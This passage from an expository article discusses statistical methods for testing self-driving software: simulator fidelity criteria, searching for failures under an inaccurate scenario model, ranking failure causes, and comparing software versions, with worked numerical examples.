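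False failures are easier to correct than missed ones, because the tester can repeat a sample of the failing scenarios on a test track or in a better simulator and see what share are real. Finding the missed failures would mean repeating the runs that passed. If the simulator misses half of the failures in this example, only about one passing run in 200,000 is a missed failure.

### Checking a simulator against road tests

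Zhao and colleagues argue that testing driving software with selected scenarios still lacks a statistical basis. Testers do not know when to stop, how much risk remains when they do, or how the fidelity of a simulator affects a safety claim. To measure fidelity, they propose a criterion called Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator satisfies it if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where θ̂ₛ and θ̂ᵣ are the failure rates estimated from simulation and from road tests, ε is the permitted difference and 1 − α is the required confidence.

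They illustrate it with invented numbers, counting near misses as failures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. To pass, the simulator must have at least a 95% probability of being within two percentage points of the road rate. The calculated probability is 83%, so it does not pass. After the developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and just passes. The developers then run 50,000 scenarios, which give a rate of 2.83% with a narrow confidence interval. They widen the interval by two points on each side to allow for the simulator's error, which gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.7% to 5.0%.

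The 500 road scenarios alone give a 95% interval of 1.8% to 5.0%, which is narrower and has a higher confidence level. The road rate has a standard error of 0.81 points, so even a perfect simulator cannot satisfy the criterion at 95% for a permitted difference ε below about 1.6 points. Since the tester adds ε to both sides, the final interval can never be narrower than the one from the road tests. Zhao and colleagues expect more simulation to allow a smaller ε, but the road sample limits how small it can be.

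The simulation would be more useful if the tester could measure its error once and apply the result to later versions of the software, but doing so assumes that the error stays the same across versions. The procedure also lets developers adjust the simulator until it matches the same 500 road scenarios, so some of the agreement comes from the adjustment, as it does in traffic models calibrated to crash rates. Zhao and colleagues point out that the rates can also match when the failures are very different.

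The criterion requires a lot of driving when failures are rare. If the true rate is one in 100,000, meeting the criterion takes about 380,000 road scenarios, even when the permitted difference is as large as the rate itself. At two kilometres per scenario, that is about 760,000 kilometres. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation breaks down for such rare events and leave a Bayesian version to future work. Testers can use near misses instead, but they must then assume that a simulator that reproduces near misses also reproduces crashes.

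### Finding and ranking failures with a wrong model

O'Kelly and colleagues and Norden and colleagues both reply that their search finds dangerous scenarios efficiently even when P0 is inaccurate. A simple model from software testing, which Zhao and colleagues adapt to cars, helps to show when this is true. Suppose a fault causes failures in a share q of real scenarios, and developers remove it completely once a test reveals it. If each test reveals it with probability d, the expected failure probability after t tests is

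q(1 − d)ᵗ.

Testing on random real scenarios gives d = q, so a search is better whenever d is greater than q. With q = 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand random scenarios leave 95% of the expected risk, while a thousand runs of a search that reveals the fault in 1% of its runs leave about 0.004%. P0 can therefore be very inaccurate and the search will still be far better than random driving. But if P0 cannot produce the failure, d is zero and the search removes none of the risk, while road driving would eventually reveal the fault. The reply is therefore right about failures that P0 includes.

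Ranking failures by probability requires a more accurate model. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that often causes failures, so engineers need to be able to tell the two kinds apart.

An inaccurate model can lead engineers to rank the causes of failure in the wrong order. This happens if the example includes a second number, y, that describes glare from the sun. It is independent of x and has a standard normal distribution both in the model and in reality. The system also fails when y is at least 4.1. According to the model, glare causes 2.1 failures per 100,000 scenarios and aggressive drivers cause 1.0, so engineers would work on glare first. In reality, aggressive drivers cause 5.3 failures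 per 100,000, two and a half times as many as glare.

Ranking individual scenarios by their density under P0 adds another problem, because a common type of failure may consist of many scenarios that are each unlikely. If a typical rain failure has twice the density of a typical glare failure, but glare failures occupy ten times as much of the scenario space, glare will cause about five times as many failures. Adding up the weights of all the failing runs of each type avoids this problem but doesn't correct errors in P0.

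### When a comparison of two versions survives

A tester often wants to know only whether a new version of the software is safer than the old one. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of scenarios in which the two versions fail, the identity gives

P∗(A₁)/P∗(A₂) = P0(A₁)/P0(A₂) × E[w | A₁]/E[w | A₂].

The model error cancels if P0 understates both versions' failure probabilities by the same factor, which is most likely when the versions fail in similar scenarios. For example, suppose the old version fails only when x reaches 4.265. An update that handles aggressive drivers up to x = 4.5 fails in similar scenarios, but an update that handles all aggressive drivers and fails in glare when y reaches 4.1 does not.

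| Failures per 100,000 scenarios | Model | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, fails when x ≥ 4.265 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| First update, fails when x ≥ 4.5 | 0.34 | 2.1 |
| Second update, fails when y ≥ 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

For the first update, the model predicts that failures fall by a factor of 2.9, and they actually fall by a factor of 2.5. The comparison is nearly right even though both estimated failure rates are wrong by a factor of five or six. The second update fails in different scenarios, so the model predicts that it is twice as dangerous as the old version, when it is actually two and a half times safer.

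If the new version fails only in scenarios where the old one also failed, it is at least as safe under every distribution, so the direction of the comparison does not depend on P0. A tester can look for new failures by running both versions on the same scenarios, including those that the search found for each version. Finding none does not prove that none exist, but a single new failure shows that the ranking depends on P0.

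If P0's errors affect the two policies differently, the ranking can tolerate more error when the gap between their estimated failure rates is larger. On the simulated I-80, the lidar policy reached the same danger threshold at least 2.7 times as often as the vision policy. The ranking would be wrong only if P0 understated the probability of the vision policy's dangerous scenarios by a factor at least 2.7 times as large as the factor for the lidar policy's. That is possible, since the two policies use different sensors and may fail in different situations.

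The model error does not cancel when a simulated failure rate is compared with a human crash rate from police records, because only the simulated rate contains that error. In the example, a human driver who crashed in three of every 100,000 scenarios would look three times as dangerous as the software, even though the software fails almost twice as often as that driver crashes.
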